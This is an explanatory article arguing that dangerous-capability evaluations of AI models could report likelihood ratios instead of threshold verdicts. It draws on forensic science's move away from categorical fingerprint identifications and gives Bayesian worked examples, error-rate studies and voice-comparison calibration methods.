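# Likelihood ratios instead of pass-or-fail verdicts in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

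## What is a likelihood ratio, and what does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a company's computer network. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run them too. They usually report a threshold verdict, which states whether the model has reached a defined capability level. Forensic scientists long reported similar verdicts, stating that a fingerprint or a bullet did or did not come from a given source. Many of them now prefer the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if a rival proposition is true. For an AI model, such a ratio would measure how strongly a test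 result points towards or away from danger, but it would not settle whether the model is dangerous.

### What the tests ask

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how well, "in specific conditions". A capability differs from an inclination. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if it obeys a malicious user. Dangerous-capability evaluations therefore measure what a model would enable a particular person or group to do.

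A biology test of this kind need not involve anything hazardous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes 108 questions adapted from ProtocolQA, a dataset about laboratory procedures. The question writers took common published protocols, put a serious error into each, described the result of following the flawed version, and asked how to fix it. In a made-up example, the model might read a recipe for copying DNA with one temperature far too high, learn that no DNA appeared, and have to say what to change. OpenAI removed the original multiple-choice options so that the model had to write its own answers. For comparison, 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test, and their median score was 42%.

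The usual cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for the company's coding model on 40 such challenges from past professional-level competitions. The model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 10, and three other models that anyone can download solved between 7 and 11.

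Scores like these measure performance in a test, and inferring harm in the world from them takes many further assumptions. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed four times in five on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to the institute's own testing set-up, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, and to tasks similar to those in its narrow collection. More realistic tests require fewer assumptions, but still require some. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active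 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

The gap is even wider in biology, because someone has to do the physical work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of access to mid-2025 models on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

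Tests can also miss things a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. Better prompts, better tools or more computing time might have revealed worse behaviour. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the medical-testing terms "false negative" for a dangerous capability that exists but remains undetected and "false positive" for a case where evaluators overestimate what the model can do.

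### From scores to a threshold verdict

Thresholds matter because developers have published "if-then commitments" to act when a model crosses them, such as tightening security, restricting use and monitoring more closely if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Meta's framework has three levels, "moderate" (release with suitable precautions), "high" (do not release) and "critical" (stop development), and Meta rated its coding model "moderate". Anthropic similarly judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of the next level.

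Such a verdict is easy to act on, but it leaves out a great deal. "Not reached" covers both a model that failed a searching test badly and one that narrowly failed a weak test, though the first result is far more reassuring. Anthropic added that it held its judgement "with some uncertainty", but a reader cannot tell how much of that judgement came from the test results and how much from what the company already believed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an alternative. The reviewers wanted to know how strongly the outcomes supported the developer's claims, as well as whether the model had passed or failed.

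### Why evidence needs two propositions

To measure that strength, an evaluator needs two competing statements, called a proposition pair. *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016), a primer for lawyers from the European network of forensic laboratories, explains why one statement is not enough. Suppose a laboratory finds gunshot residue on a suspect's hands. The residue is "consistent with" the suspect having fired a gun, but it may be just as consistent with the suspect having stood near someone else who did. If so, it doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

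For an AI model the pair might be:

- The model can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon.
- The model cannot.

The likelihood ratio for a test result is then

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the model has the capability) ÷ P(result, if it does not)

where P stands for probability. A ratio above 1 supports the first proposition and a ratio below 1 supports the second. At exactly 1 the result is neutral, however impressive it looks.

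Choosing the pair of hypotheses matters as much as calculating the ratio. Champod and colleagues separate questions about where a trace came from and questions about what someone did, and warn that the same finding may be drastically stronger evidence on one than on the other. Similarly, a high score on the protocol questions may be strong evidence that a model can correct written laboratory procedures, but much weaker evidence that it can guide a novice through months of practical work.

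### A worked example

A hypothetical test is positive for 80% of models that have the capability and 10% of models that lack it. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 10 = 8. The test is negative for the other 20% of models with the capability and the other 90% of those without it, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 90, or about 0.22.

Neither number is yet a probability that the model is dangerous. For that one also needs the prior odds, the odds on the capability before anyone saw the result. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, takes a simple form when written in odds:

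posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the result into account. With prior odds of 1 to 9, a positive result gives posterior odds of 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47%. A negative result gives posterior odds of about 0.025 to 1, a probability of about 2.4%.

Counting gives the same answer and may be easier to trust. If 100 of 1,000 models have the capability, the test is positive for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 that lack it. Of these 170 positive results, only 80, or 47%, come from models with the capability. Of the 830 negative results, 20, or 2.4%, come from models that have it.

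Small changes in the second probability have large effects. If only 1% of harmless models tested positive, the ratio for a positive result would be 80 and the probability would rise to about 90%. Raising the first probability from 80% to 100% would only move the ratio from 8 to 10. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) write in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper about convincing but empty results from generative AI, that evidence "lives in the denominator". Testing harmless models is therefore as necessary as testing dangerous ones.

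Both probabilities must also describe the procedure the evaluator used. Suppose the 80% and 10% were the chances of success on a single attempt, and the evaluator, like Meta's team, allowed ten attempts and counted any success as a pass. If the attempts were independent, a harmless model would pass about 65% of the time and a capable one almost always. The ratio for a pass would drop from 8 to about 1.5, while failing all ten would become overwhelming evidence that the capability was absent. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a model that fails once for lack of some knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason.

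### Bits

Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, and statisticians often call the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. In the example, a positive result adds 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a negative result subtracts about 2.2. The prior odds of 1 to 9 are about −3.2 bits, so a positive result brings the total to about −0.2 bits, just short of even odds.

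The scale is symmetric for evidence for and against, so ratios of 8 and 1/8 are the same distance from zero. Bits from independent results can also be added. Two positive results worth 3 bits each give 6 bits, a ratio of 64, which would raise the probability in the example from 10% to about 88%. The results must be independent both among models with the capability and among models without it. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that successes sharing a cause, such as test questions that leaked into the training data, add much less evidence than the same number of independent successes. A second test that repeats the first one's questions may add nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) already uses bits to express the evidence from finding a harmful output and from finding none.

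### Evidence, belief and action

The statistician Richard Royall separated three questions that a single verdict tends to combine: what the data show, what one should believe, and how one should act. In the invented example, the ratio of 8 answers the first question. It depends on the test and the two propositions being compared, and two people who disagree about everything else can both accept it. Their beliefs after seeing the result also depend on what they believed before.

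| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

One person might start with a 1% probability that the model has the dangerous capability because it is small and weak at everything else, while another might start at 50% because the model's predecessor came close to the threshold. In forensic practice, different people assess the starting probability and the likelihood ratio. Champod and colleagues hold that an expert should speak only about the probability of the findings given each proposition, and let the court judge how probable the propositions themselves are.

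The decision to add safeguards also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose that safeguards work, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would do 100 times as much damage as they cost. Then they are worth adding whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A developer who started at 10% should add them after either test result, because even the 2.4% probability after a negative result is above that cut-off. If the damage were only three times the cost, the cut-off would be about 33%, and the test result would determine whether to add them.

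Not everyone accepts that the division is this clean. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), one of a series of critical blog posts, says that Royall's scheme sounds sensible "at first". One difficulty, which Kamitani and Shirakawa concede, is that the ratio takes the propositions as fixed and does not show how they were chosen. An evaluator could look at a model's score, set the threshold just above it, and produce a respectable-looking ratio for a proposition built to fit the result. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the propositions and the scoring rule before the test, but the ratio alone does not show whether they did.

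### The commonest misreading

In the example, after a result with a likelihood ratio of 8, the probability that the model has the capability is 47%, so the model is still slightly more likely to lack it. Reading the ratio as "the model is eight times more likely to be dangerous than not" would put that probability at 89%. This reading confuses the probability of the result if the model has the capability with the probability that the model has the capability given the result. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

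Champod and colleagues illustrate the likelihood ratio with a burglary. A forensic expert reports that the glass fragments on a suspect's clothes are about 2,000 times more probable if he broke the window than if he had nothing to do with it. They write that it would be fallacious to conclude from this that he very probably smashed the window. The number measures only the strength of the glass evidence, and whether he did it also depends on the rest of the case, such as whether he was in another town that night.

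People can make the same mistake with error rates. Because the invented test is positive for only 10% of harmless models, someone may suppose that a model with a positive result has only a 10% chance of being harmless, when the chance is 53%. The mistake can also lead people to underestimate the danger. If an official already had good reason to put the odds at 3 to 1 that a model had the capability, a positive result would raise them to 24 to 1. An official who mistook the likelihood ratio of 8 for the final odds would underestimate those odds by a factor of three.

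## Why did many forensic scientists reject categorical conclusions?

For most of the last century, fingerprint examiners testified that a mark from a crime scene came from the defendant's finger, that it did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. They did not give courts a likelihood ratio or any other probability. Examiners of bullets, shoe prints, handwriting and bite marks reported similar conclusions. Critics' logical objection to these categorical conclusions is that nobody can infer the source of a print from a comparison without also taking a view on the rest of the case. Their empirical objection is that, for most techniques, nobody had measured how often examiners were wrong. The two objections call for different remedies, and forensic scientists still disagree about which to adopt.

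### From a match to an identification

According to *After Uniqueness* (2018), an article for judges and lawyers, examiners used to assume that every finger, gun barrel and shoe sole had a unique pattern. They concluded that if two impressions were clear enough and their patterns agreed, they had to share a source. Some examiners testified that an identification ruled out everyone else on earth with 100% certainty and that their method had an error rate of zero.

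The claim that every fingerprint is unique cannot justify categorical conclusions. Nobody can verify it by comparing every finger with every other, and examiners work only from smudged, partial or distorted impressions. Every face may be unique too, but people still mistake one person for another in a bad photograph.

*Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US* (Evett, Berger et al., 2017) distinguishes a match from an identification. Two samples match if they differ no more than samples from the same source would be expected to. Matching samples can still come from different sources, so the weight of a match depends on how rare the shared features are. An examiner who declares an identification also judges a coincidental match so improbable that the court can ignore it.

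In 2004 an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, and it was wrong. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) later cited an international committee's finding that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake.

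### What an identification takes for granted

Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, treats "identification" as a claim that the probability of a common source is 1, and "exclusion" as a claim that it is 0. By Bayes' theorem, this probability depends on the prior odds as well as on the prints.

Suppose an examiner finds a degree of similarity that is 10,000 times more probable if the defendant left the mark than if someone else did. If the other evidence puts the odds that he left it at 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 10,000 to 1, and the examiner can reasonably call this an identification. Now suppose the police found him by searching a database, nothing else connects him to the crime, and a million other people could equally well have left the mark. The posterior odds are then about 1 to 100, so an identification would almost certainly be wrong,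 even though the prints are just as similar as before.

The examiner also has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly identifying an innocent person is 10 times as bad as failing to identify a guilty one, an identification is worth declaring only if the probability that it is correct exceeds about 91%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the probability must exceed 99.9%. Examiners make such trade-offs, whether or not they say so. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* notes that fingerprint examiners' thresholds favour avoiding false identifications, even though this means more false exclusions.

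Most people would probably endorse that preference, but the objection is that examiners shouldn't be the ones to apply it. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* considers examiners who lower their threshold when the other evidence against a suspect looks strong. They learn about that evidence mainly from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. The court will then count the same evidence again, without knowing that it has already influenced the fingerprint result.

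A similar objection applies to a threshold verdict on an AI model, but it is weaker when the developer who judges the test also decides on the safeguards, because the developer must eventually weigh prior odds and consequences anyway. An outside reader of the verdict is closer to the court's position.

Examiners have a fair answer to part of this. If the similarity were a billion times more probable under a common source than under different sources, even prior odds of one to a million would become posterior odds of 1,000 to 1, so the exact prior would matter little. The logical objection matters most when the evidence is only moderately strong. Experiments are needed to show whether a smudged fingerprint or a scratched bullet ever provides evidence as strong as examiners assumed.

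### What the American reviews found

In 2009, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed forensic science in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The committee argued that courts should want to know whether a technique rests on a reliable scientific method, and how much it relies on human interpretation that error or bias could taint. It cited experiments in which researchers changed examiners' decisions about the same fingerprint just by presenting it in a different context.

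*Badly fragmented forensic science system needs overhaul*, the National Academies' press release about the report, gives the report's best-known finding, that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific individual or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The committee also found that courts could not be relied on to filter out the other methods. In reported criminal cases, trial judges rarely excluded or restricted prosecutors' experts, and appeal courts routinely let those decisions stand.

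PCAST reported more evidence of harm in 2016. By then, DNA tests had exonerated 342 defendants, many of whom juries had convicted partly on faulty expert testimony. In 2002 the FBI had used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and found that 11% of the matches paired hairs from different people. A later review found scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the cases where prosecutors had used FBI hair testimony against a defendant at trial.

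PCAST asked whether studies had shown each technique to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suited its use. Bite-mark analysis failed badly, with false-positive rates typically above 10% and examiners unable to agree even on whether an injury was a human bite. Firearms and footwear comparison had too little good research to support them. Fingerprint comparison passed, but PCAST thought its false-positive rate would surprise jurors. The rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another.

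These findings discredit claims of certainty, but they do not by themselves show that likelihood ratios are better. An examiner can make up a ratio of a million as easily as a claim of certainty, and neither deserves much trust without testing.

### A test of 169 fingerprint examiners

The lower of those two fingerprint figures comes from *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), which reports an experiment by researchers at the FBI Laboratory and the research organisation Noblis. They gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744. Each pair contained a mark of the kind people leave at crime scenes and a print taken under controlled conditions. In 520 pairs, both came from the same finger. The researchers deliberately made the other 224 difficult by searching an FBI database of more than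 58 million people for prints that resembled the mark but came from someone else.

The software first showed examiners the mark alone. In 23% of all decisions, they judged it too poor to use and moved on to the next pair. Otherwise they saw the second print and chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive.

Examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.1%, counting only marks they considered good enough for an identification. False exclusions were far more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner working independently would have caught all six.

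These rates depend on how inconclusive answers are counted. Ulery and colleagues counted an answer as an error only if it contradicted the known truth, so inconclusive answers never counted as errors but were still included in the total. Examiners correctly excluded about 88% of the different-finger pairs on average, which leaves roughly 3,600 definite answers. Six errors in 3,600 is 1 in 600, compared with 1 in 680 if the inconclusive answers are included. *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016), a blog post reproducing remarks on the council's report, gives the rate as 1 in 600, or 1 in 300 after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

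The difference is small here, but under this rule an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect record. One participant came fairly close, making no false exclusions but correctly excluding only 5% of the different-finger pairs. Across the whole group, individual examiners reached a definite conclusion on between 15% and 64% of the same-finger pairs they saw. Some of that spread is chance, because each examiner saw only about 69 such pairs. Differences in skill and in willingness to risk mistakes may explain some of the rest, but a court that hears only "identification" or "inconclusive" cannot tell the two apart.

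The study also had limits that its designers acknowledged. The participants knew they were taking a test, most had volunteered, and the experiment left out the second checks that many laboratories use.

### Should examiners keep the categories and publish their error rates?

PCAST proposed keeping something like the categories and measuring how well examiners use them. Because outsiders cannot inspect each step of a method that depends on human judgement, PCAST suggested treating the examiner as a "black box". Researchers give many examiners many samples whose true source the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. In court, the examiner may then report a "proposed identification", together with the method's false-positive rate and its sensitivity, the share of true matches it detects.

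This approach has strong advantages. It tests the statement that the court will hear, needs no statistical model of fingerprints, and prevents examiners from substituting long experience for a measured record. It is also closer to the likelihood ratio than the dispute suggests. The sensitivity is the probability that an examiner reports "identification" if the prints share a source, and the false-positive rate is the probability that the examiner reports it if they do not. Dividing the sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio for a report of "identification".

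Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) supply the numbers for such a calculation in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. They gave 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different fingers. The last column of the table shows the first percentage divided by the second.

| Examiner's answer | Prints from same finger | Prints from different fingers | Likelihood ratio for same finger |
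|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% | about 300 |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | about 1.4 |
| Mark of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% | about 0.9 |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% | about 0.06 |

A ratio of about 300 is strong evidence but far from certainty, and in the database example above the defendant would still very probably be innocent. The ratio is also based on few errors. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to different-finger pairs, so 0.2% is only about 20 false identifications. One participant made most of them, and without that person the ratio would have been at least twice as high.

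Even an inconclusive answer can be informative. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* reports a study of 228 US firearms examiners, whose definite conclusions were rarely wrong. Inconclusive answers were common, especially when the cartridge cases came from different guns. An inconclusive result in that study was therefore mild evidence for the defendant, which a juror would be unlikely to guess from the word "inconclusive".

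Evett and colleagues nevertheless reject PCAST's remedy. They find it absurd for a scientist to give a categorical opinion while telling the court that it may be wrong, and they object that the opinion is still about the source of the evidence, which is for the jury to decide. They accept that many examiners have worked like black boxes, but they want examiners to explain their reasoning rather than have courts design procedures around the lack of an explanation.

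They also think that counting errors discards information, because an average false-positive rate gives the same weight to a pristine print and a barely usable one. In the data from Ulery and colleagues, four of the five marks that led to false identifications came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with glue vapour and grey powder, although such marks made up only 18% of those in the different-finger pairs. An examiner with a mark from that surface should therefore not quote the overall rate. PCAST had partly anticipated this problem, since it wanted experts to show that the samples in the studies were relevant to the case and, where possible, to use the specific features of the prints.

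The two camps disagree less about testing. Evett and colleagues also want scientists to examine samples with known answers, but they want them to report the strength of the evidence. A good method should then produce large likelihood ratios when the prosecution's proposition is true and small ones when the defence's is true. This design seems better where examiners can use it, because it distinguishes strong cases from borderline ones. Counting errors is at least a first step for a discipline whose examiners have only ever given three answers.

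### Morrison's case for data and models

Morrison agrees with PCAST that data are needed and with Evett and colleagues that likelihood ratios are needed. He argues that examiners may be wrong about how they reached a conclusion, because people are poor at observing their own thinking, and that they cannot suppress cognitive bias by trying harder. He would therefore replace examiners' perception and judgement with measurements, relevant data and statistical models, and test the complete system under the conditions of real cases.

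Evett and colleagues had already objected that the perfect database never exists. A laboratory that finds fibres on a suspect's coat may have only a survey of clothing done some years earlier in another town, and somebody has to judge whether it is relevant. Putting that judgement into software does not make it objective. Morrison agrees that people must choose the data, but points out that they can choose it before analysing the items in the case, when they cannot know which side the choice will help. That is a good answer to the worry about bias, but it does not help a laboratory that has no suitable data. It is still disputed whether experts may then supply a likelihood ratio from judgement.

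Morrison objects more strongly than most to likelihood ratios based on untested judgement. He thinks they may delay reform, because examiners can adopt the vocabulary without the measurements. By his account, laboratories widely adopted the full approach for DNA in the 1990s, but only a minority of practitioners use it to compare voices. In one survey, 13% of laboratories used likelihood ratios for glass, and in many other branches the figure was close to zero.

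### What European guidance requires

The European network of forensic laboratories, ENFSI, approved a more permissive guideline in 2015. It requires a likelihood ratio in every report that evaluates findings for a court, in every discipline. If the propositions concern what someone did, the scientist should list the possible findings before the examination and assign each a probability under both propositions. This makes it harder to adjust the expectations to fit the result. The probabilities may come from published data or documented expertise, but they must be numbers. The final report may give the ratio itself or a verbal equivalent, such as "moderately strong support" for a ratio between 100 and 1,000.

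ENFSI's guideline does not cover categorical identifications from fingerprints, handwriting, firearms and similar comparisons, because such conclusions go beyond assessing the findings. ENFSI still expects examiners who make such identifications to be able to justify the balance of probabilities behind them. A European laboratory could therefore follow the guideline in its glass and fibre reports while its fingerprint examiners continued to declare identifications.

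The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the current guidance for England and Wales, gives categorical opinions a narrower role. Experts may use them to exclude an item or person as a source, or to classify a material when no plausible alternative remains, such as a drug identified by several independent tests. The Regulator defines a categorical opinion as a judgement that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. Few comparisons of smudged prints could meet that standard, though the Regulator still plans to issue separate guidance for individual disciplines.

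Where the data allow it, the Regulator prefers a calculated likelihood ratio, and the precision of the report depends on what lies behind it:

- With a large, relevant and reliable dataset, the expert gives the ratio to one or two significant figures.
- With limited data that another expert can inspect, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred", and a verbal equivalent.
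- With nothing but experience, the expert uses words alone and says that other experts may well disagree.

Nobody may convert the words back into a number. The Regulator also wants experts to take regular tests with known answers, preferably without knowing they are being tested. This partly meets PCAST's request.

### What laboratories do now

In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21043-4, an international standard on forensic interpretation (ISO, 2025). Its requirements apply to all forensic disciplines, and to opinions based on human judgement as well as those based on statistical models. The standard exempts cases in which an analysis answers the question directly, such as the chemical identification of a substance. A companion part, ISO 21043-5, covers reporting.

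ISO 21043 still allows categorical conclusions. A description of its European edition lists helping courts to understand "probabilistic or categorical opinions" among its uses. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) explains how a laboratory can satisfy the standard and also use tested, data-based likelihood ratios. Since the standard also allows direct human judgement, a laboratory can presumably conform without using such ratios.

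ISO standards are voluntary, but accreditation bodies can require laboratories to follow them. According to the *addendum to response to EA-4-23* (2025), European accreditation guidance on opinions and interpretations now directs forensic laboratories to ISO 21043-4 and 21043-5. Practice in Europe was already mixed by 2018, when *After Uniqueness* reported that ratios based on expert judgement had become established in many European countries and that fingerprint experts there sometimes gave values as high as ten million. A study of the size described above could not confirm such a high value by counting errors.

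American laboratories have long reported likelihood ratios for DNA. For fingerprints, the US Army's forensic laboratory announced in 2017 that it would report how many times more probable the observed similarity is if the prints share a source than if they don't, using a database of known pairs and software that scores the similarity. But the older categories are still in use. The examiners whom Hicklin and colleagues tested answered with identifications, exclusions and inconclusives, as did the participants in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, a 2025 study of where examiners draw the line between "inconclusive" and "identification".

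## How is a forensic likelihood ratio calculated and tested?

To produce a defensible likelihood ratio, a scientist has to define the alternatives, collect reference data, fit a statistical model and test the result on cases with known answers. An evaluator of an AI model would need a counterpart to each step. Voice comparison is a good example because its researchers developed many of the testing methods, and because a person's voice varies from one sample to the next, unlike their DNA profile.

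In *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, Morrison and Poh describe a typical case, in which the question is whether a suspect made a mobile phone call that the police intercepted. The caller's speech is lively, and the phone's compression has distorted it. The police also have a recorded interview in which the suspect gives subdued answers in an echoing room with noisy ventilation.

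### The propositions and the relevant population

The first proposition is that the same person is speaking on both recordings. The second is that two different people are speaking, but it is incomplete until the scientist specifies who else might have made the call. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, call this group the relevant population. It may be very large, such as all men who speak the language with the accent heard on the call, or a single person. If the defence says the suspect's brother made the call, a ratio calculated against men in general does not measure how strongly the recordings favour the suspect over his brother.

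The scientist then needs recordings of people from the relevant population as reference data. Some pairs must come from the same speaker and others from two different speakers. One recording in each pair should resemble the phone call and the other the interview. The conditions to match include background noise, the microphone, the length of the speech and how loudly the person speaks. The time between recordings also matters, because voices change over the years.

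The scientist has to judge whether the reference data are close enough to the case. Morrison and colleagues want the scientist to explain that judgement to the court and describe the data so that another expert can dispute the judgement. If no suitable data exist, the scientist should stop the analysis.

### Why similarity is not enough

The numerator of the ratio measures how similar the two items are. The denominator measures typicality, which is how common the observed features are in the relevant population. In a simple DNA case, if a suspect left a complete, unmixed stain, his profile is certain to match it, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is the probability that an unrelated person would match.

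At each place on the genome that the laboratory examines, a person has two genetic variants, one from each parent. If 10% of the variants in the population are of one type and 5% are of another, the probability that a random person has this pair is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 1%. The likelihood ratio for a match is therefore 100. If the frequencies were 40% and 30%, the probability would be 24%, and the ratio would be only about 4 for an equally exact match. Ratios from independent places multiply, so three places with ratios of 100 give a combined ratio of one million.

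With voices, the numerator varies too, because nobody speaks exactly the same way twice. In *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, Morrison (2016) simulated a population whose true distributions he knew, so he could calculate the correct ratios. His numbers have no units, but they can serve as pitches in hertz in an invented example, although real systems use far more than pitch. In this example, men in the relevant population average 120 hertz, individual men's averages have a standard deviation of 20 hertz, and each man's recordings have a standard deviation of 10 hertz around his own average.

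The likelihood ratio is 2.2 if the suspect and the call both average 120 hertz, and 3.3 if both average 140 hertz. The match is exact in both cases, but the second ratio is higher because fewer other men would produce a call at 140 hertz.

Now suppose the suspect's pitch averages 140 hertz and the call differs from that by 20 hertz. If the call is at 120 hertz, the ratio is 0.3, which is evidence that he did not make it. If it is at 160 hertz, the ratio is 1.5, which is weak evidence that he did, because he rarely speaks at that pitch but other men do so even more rarely. A method that considered only the 20-hertz difference would give about 0.5 in both cases, wrongly treating the high-pitched call as evidence against his having made it. In Morrison's simulations, the typical error of a difference-only method was about four times that of a method that modelled the measurements directly.

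Morrison concludes that nobody should use similarity-only methods. Vergeer (2026) disagrees, arguing in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* that even these methods improve on the prior odds alone if they are well calibrated. In the pitch example, 0.5 is the right ratio for someone who knows only that the recordings are 20 hertz apart, and using it is better on average than ignoring the evidence. But a scientist who has also measured the call at 160 hertz should use that measurement if the data allow it.

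Morrison (2025), in *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios*, usually recommends "common-source" methods, which model pairs of items from many sources, because scientists rarely have enough relevant data to model one particular suspect. Vergeer finds that the best-performing methods are generally the hardest to build. The exception is a common-source method that models the measurements directly, which performs well and needs relatively little data.

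### The same recordings with a different population

The invented example also shows how much the likelihood ratio depends on the relevant population. With the suspect's average still at 140 hertz and the call at 160, about 0.54% of the suspect's recordings would fall within a one-hertz band around 160. The table compares this percentage with the percentages for three reference populations that differ only in average pitch.

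| Average pitch of reference population | Recordings in the same one-hertz band | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hertz | 0.05% | 11 |
| 120 hertz | 0.36% | 1.5 |
| 140 hertz | 1.2% | 0.45 |

The recordings and measurements are the same in every row, but the evidence favours the prosecution in the first two rows and the defence in the third. A scientist could get the wrong result by choosing reference speakers with the wrong accent or age, or the right speakers recorded in the wrong conditions. People tend to raise their pitch when they raise their voices, so recordings of quiet conversation would be a poor reference for a shouted phone call.

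DNA laboratories deal with the same problem by deliberately lowering the ratio. The Forensic Science Regulator's *The use of allele frequency databases to assign a likelihood ratio* (2026) describes British databases that group people by broad ethnic appearance. Laboratories will probably often compare a Somali suspect with the Black African and Caribbean database, although genetic variant frequencies in Somalia are closest to those in the Middle Eastern and North African database. To allow for such mismatches, and for shared ancestry within a group, the calculation treats people in the same group as slightly related. At the recommended setting of 3%, this lowers the ratio in the earlier DNA example from 100 to about 55.

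The guidance cites a simulation of this allowance. More than 99.9% of the time, using the allowance with the database for the suspect's own group gave a lower ratio than using any of three other databases without it. That is reassuring, but the method relies on a well-developed theory of inheritance. Morrison notes that most other branches of forensic science have no such theory and must rely on data.

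### From measurements to a calibrated ratio

A voice-comparison system turns each recording into many acoustic measurements, and modelling them directly takes a great deal of data. Morrison and Poh describe a common model with 1,024 overlapping bell curves in about 28 dimensions, which requires estimating 85,988 numbers. Laboratories seldom have enough recordings to estimate them all well. The model's output may still rank pairs of recordings sensibly, with higher values for pairs that are more likely to share a speaker, but the size of each value is unreliable. Scientists therefore treat the output as a score and calibrate it, using a second, much simpler model to convert it into a likelihood ratio.

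Suppose that, in the reference data, scores average +1 for same-speaker pairs and −1 for different-speaker pairs, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 0 is then equally probable for both kinds of pair, so its ratio is 1. A score of 1.5 is about 20 times as probable for a same-speaker pair, so its ratio is about 20. If the system is well calibrated, ratios of about 20 will occur about 20 times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs.

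The conversion is correct only for the recording conditions it was fitted to. Suppose background noise makes recordings of the same person less alike, so that same-speaker scores average 0 instead of +1 while different-speaker scores stay the same. A score of 1.5 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7. A scientist who used the conversion fitted to clean recordings would report 20, overstating the evidence nearly threefold.

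### Testing on new speakers

The scientist then validates the complete system on pairs of recordings, knowing whether each pair comes from the same speaker but withholding that information from the system. The test must use speakers whose recordings were not used to fit the system, since reusing them would make it look better than it is. If speakers are scarce, the scientist can leave out one or two at a time, refit the calibration model on the rest, and test it on those left out.

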